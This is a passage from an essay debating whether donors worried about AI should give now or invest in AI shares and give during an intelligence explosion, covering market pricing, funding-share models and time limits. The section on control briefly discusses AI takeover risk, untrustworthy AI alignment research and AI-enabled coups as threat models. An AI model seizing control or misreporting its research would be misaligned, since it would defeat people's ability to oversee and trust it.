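OscarD also gave an argument that doesn't depend on past performance. Suppose AI, robotics, semiconductors and their suppliers make up about 3 per cent of the world's capital today and will make up nearly all of it after an intelligence explosion. Investors in those industries would then gain about thirtyfold over roughly a decade, or about 41 per cent a year, which is slightly below his own range. He thought more targeted bets could do better. The argument assumes that current shareholders will still own the whole industry after the explosion,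 but companies sell new shares to pay for data centres, and new companies appear. If new investors end up owning half of the industry, the gain falls to fifteenfold.

Dickens replied that if past returns are a guide, the figure to use is the long-run average for shares, about 5 per cent. If AI is a special case, OscarD needs a reason to think that other investors haven't noticed. Dickens argued that everyone can see the bet on AI has paid off, so share prices should already reflect its success. He cited research by Eugene Fama and Kenneth French on a tendency for shares that do very well for three to five years to lag behind the market afterwards, and added that funds that beat the market tend to return to average. He accepted that AI shares might still be a good investment, but not that their recent record showed it.

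An example shows what "priced in" means here. Suppose that in five years AI shares will be worth ten times as much if an intelligence explosion happens and half as much if it doesn't. Investors who require a return of 5 per cent a year would accept today's price if they put the chance of an explosion at about 8 per cent. A donor who puts it at 50 per cent expects her money to grow just over fivefold. To rely on that figure, she has to believe she judges the chance of an explosion much better than professional investors do.

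Markets could have underestimated the chance of an explosion. One of Griffes's readers observed that a mispricing can survive if it takes more than ten years to correct, because the people who spot it don't become conspicuously rich. This explanation is weaker for an explosion that may come by 2029. Or investors may expect an explosion but care less about money they would receive in one, because they would already be rich or would soon be dead. If they value a dollar after an explosion at a quarter of a dollar today, the price in the example is consistent with a 39 per cent chance of one. An altruist who would still have good uses for money after an explosion could then expect a fourfold return without knowing anything that other investors don't. But the wealth that makes investors care less about money would also leave fewer people for her to help.

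Nearly all of the gain in this example comes if an explosion happens, which is also when money is most likely to lose its usefulness. For the donor who thinks an explosion has a 50 per cent chance, waiting is better only if a dollar spent during the explosion does at least 15 per cent as much good as a dollar spent today. If money turned out to be useless in an explosion, her fivefold expected return would be worth only a quarter of what she started with.

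A commenter on Manifund's reply suggested that anyone who can reliably pick such investments should start a rival to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. The response was that obvious choices such as Anthropic and Nvidia had far outperformed the wider market in the previous few years. The commenter also held as many AI shares as possible, but denied that past performance made their future returns predictable. The fall in Anthropic's shares just after it went public supports the commenter's view.

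### A smaller share of a larger total

Manifund accepts that AI investments may do very well. Its main objection to saving is that other donors own them too. Suppose a donor can give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding, or wait until her money has grown to $10 billion. Manifund expects new donors, whose wealth is mostly in AI companies, to bring in $100 billion a year. If that also grows tenfold, to $1 trillion, her $10 billion will be about 1 per cent of the funding.

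The tenfold return does not affect this result. Without new donors, the $1 billion that others give now would also become $10 billion, and she would still provide half of the total. Her share shrinks because new donors arrive, so the argument depends on the forecast of $100 billion a year. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* gives about $400 billion as a reasonable total for the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors. It calls spending around 10 per cent of that a year "not a crazy assumption", which gives $40 billion a year, though it calls both the total and the rate highly uncertain.

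Manifund's example also seems to compare one field with all of philanthropy. A $1 billion gift can be half of this year's funding only in a small field such as AI safety, since Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations is already that large. The new donors will support many causes. If a tenth of Asterisk's $40 billion went to the donor's field, other donors there would give $4 billion a year, or $40 billion after tenfold growth.

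The next table compares giving $1 billion now, when others give $1 billion, with giving $10 billion later. It uses the same two assumptions about returns as Kaufman's example. The value of each extra dollar falls more slowly with square-root returns than with logarithmic ones.

| Others' yearly giving to the field later | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Now is 70 times better | Now is 2.6 times better |
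| $400 billion | Now is 28 times better | Now is 1.7 times better |
| $40 billion | Now is 3 times better | Later is 1.8 times better |
| $10 billion | No difference | Later is 3.2 times better |

Manifund assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to her share of funding, which is close to assuming logarithmic returns. On that assumption, she should give now even if the new money is far less than Manifund expects. But MacAskill's claim about AI workers is partly that this assumption will stop being true. If a donor can hire thousands of good AI researchers, the second $10 billion may do nearly as much good as the first. Manifund's example doesn't answer this, because it changes the amounts of money while holding the usefulness of money fixed.

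### Five per cent or half by 2029

Manifund thinks a large donor should give 30 to 50 per cent of her budget by the end of 2029. With $10 billion, she would spend $3 billion to $5 billion, six to ten times the $500 million in MacAskill's draft. If the rest then grew tenfold, she would have $50 billion to $70 billion left, between a quarter and a half less than the $95 billion she would have under MacAskill's draft.

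Very simple models can produce both recommendations. Suppose all donors act together and spend a share x of their money before the explosion, and the rest grows by a factor G. If returns are logarithmic, they want the largest value of

a × ln(x) + b × ln((1 − x) × G),

where a and b measure how much good a 1 per cent increase in spending does before and during the explosion. The best share is x = a ÷ (a + b), whatever G is. If both periods matter equally, donors should spend half early, which is the top of Manifund's range. To justify 5 per cent, they would have to think that a 1 per cent increase does 19 times as much good during the explosion as before it.

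With square-root returns, the best early share depends heavily on growth. If money works equally well in both periods, that share is 1 ÷ (1 + G). This is 9 per cent if savings grow tenfold, 5 per cent if they grow nineteenfold and 1 per cent if they grow a hundredfold, so MacAskill's figure fits well within his range of returns. But if there is also an even chance that the savings become useless, the best early share with tenfold growth rises from 9 to 29 per cent, close to the bottom of Manifund's range. Donors who agree about investment returns can therefore disagree widely about how much to spend if they differ about the risk of losing everything or about how quickly extra money stops helping.

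### What takes calendar time

Manifund also argues that gifts made now create better opportunities one to five years later. A new organisation has to work out what to do, find an approach that succeeds and earn trust. Donors who give more now can see what works and improve. Manifund therefore sees little difference between ordinary giving today and the preparatory spending that MacAskill favours.

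Suppose an organisation can't more than double its budget each year without its work getting worse, and a donor wants it to spend $80 million well in 2030. It has to spend $10 million in 2027, $20 million in 2028 and $40 million in 2029, a total of $70 million before 2030. If much of the useful work in 2030 will depend on organisations like this, 5 per cent is probably too low even by MacAskill's own reasoning. If AI workers remove the limit on growth, the donor can skip most of the early spending. Manifund doubts that donors can go from small gifts to huge ones quickly. It names the billionaire MacKenzie Scott as the best-known person to have tried, but gives no evidence about how well her gifts have worked.

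Some projects are slow for physical reasons. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Carol N (2026) posted Manifund's reply, the commenter Denkenberger gave the examples of growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. Cheap AI researchers could plan these projects faster but could not shorten a growing season. Denkenberger wanted to finish such work well before AGI because he expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise sharply as AGI approaches.

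Elections have fixed dates as well. Manifund expected $20 billion of spending on the 2026 American election and probably much more in 2028, and thinks it would be extremely valuable to have wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion. The next president will take office in January 2029, so money saved for the explosion may come too late to affect who that is. But campaigns' ability to absorb $20 billion doesn't show that another million would elect wiser leaders, since opponents raise money too. Manifund's other suggestions for spending a few hundred million dollars quickly include buying Hampshire College, though it isn't clear that this would be a good use of the money.

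### Who would still be in control

MacAskill suggests that donors could eventually let an AI that shares their aims run a foundation. Manifund thinks that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend) sounds like letting AI take over. Manifund would rather spend while humans still have power and use today's AI for the many tasks it can already do.

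Donors could pay AI systems to do research without surrendering control to them, and people could check the work. But the plan is awkward for alignment research, because if donors can't trust the AI, they may not be able to rely on its findings, and if they can, much of the problem is already solved and their money is less necessary. The plan works best while AI systems are capable enough to help but still weak enough for people to supervise. That period might be short, and a donor who expects to recognise it needs staff who have been working with such systems for some time.

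Mowshowitz's objection, which Denkenberger quoted under Carol N's post, is broader. He thinks anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend as fast as possible on making it go well. He argues that by the time MacAskill's donor is ready to give, everyone may be dead or humanity may have lost. If things are going well, there will be plenty of funding and the best chances to influence events will have passed. He accepts that donors may hedge against different futures and that people may save for their own use. But he calls investing in AI in order to give more later "a really bad bet" and says that, if anything, it speeds up the danger.

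Mowshowitz's argument is weakest where it assumes that no important choices will remain once the explosion begins. MacAskill and Davidson's proposal is about a period when AI is already doing most of the research but the outcome is still undecided. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, Mowshowitz is almost certainly right, since a foundation could hardly sell its shares and choose recipients in time. If it lasts five years, many decisions about who controls AI could still be open. Whether investing speeds up AI, as he fears, depends on what the donor buys. Money in a company's funding round pays for its computers, whereas buying existing shares from another investor gives the company nothing directly. In either case, a foundation with most of its wealth in AI shares would lose money if governments slowed AI down, and might become less willing to support a slowdown.

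### Preventing catastrophe or improving what follows

Denkenberger noticed that MacAskill hardly mentions risk in the conversation. Carol N thought this explained much of his disagreement with Mowshowitz. MacAskill believes futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so aiming for the best of them matters far more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees is less worried that a catastrophe will come before she has spent her money. She may also see more clearly how to improve the future once the intelligence explosion is under way.

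Whether it is better to reduce the risk of AI takeover or to improve futures without takeover depends partly on how good those futures would otherwise be. In Forethought's comparison of arrival dates, MacAskill valued a future without takeover at 0.068 out of a possible 1 if AI arrives in 2035. If the risk of takeover is 20 per cent, removing it completely would add 0.2 × 0.068 = 0.0136. Raising the average value of a future without takeover from 0.068 to 0.085 would add the same amount (0.8 × 0.017). A donor who thinks almost any future without takeover would be very good, and values it at 0.9, would favour reducing the risk. On her estimate, removing it adds 0.18 (0.2 × 0.9), while making every such future perfect adds only 0.08 (0.8 × 0.1).

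These figures measure how much there is to gain, not how much a dollar can achieve or when. A donor who cares mostly about takeover might save part of her money if she thinks the most useful safety research will require help from advanced AI. A donor who cares mostly about the quality of the future might spend early, because some choices that determine it may be made early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that people can't always leave the challenges of an explosion to future AI systems and should begin preparing now.

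A coup is one of the main dangers of early arrival in Forethought's comparison. Laws and company rules against a coup have to be in place before anyone has an AI workforce large enough to attempt one, and after a successful coup a donor might not be allowed to spend her savings on opposing it. If she considers this the main threat to a good future, she has reason to pay for lawyers and campaigners before 2029, even if she agrees with MacAskill that survival is the smaller problem. She has more reason to save if she hopes to pay for moral philosophy or poor people's access to AI advisers, because both should be much cheaper once the explosion has begun.
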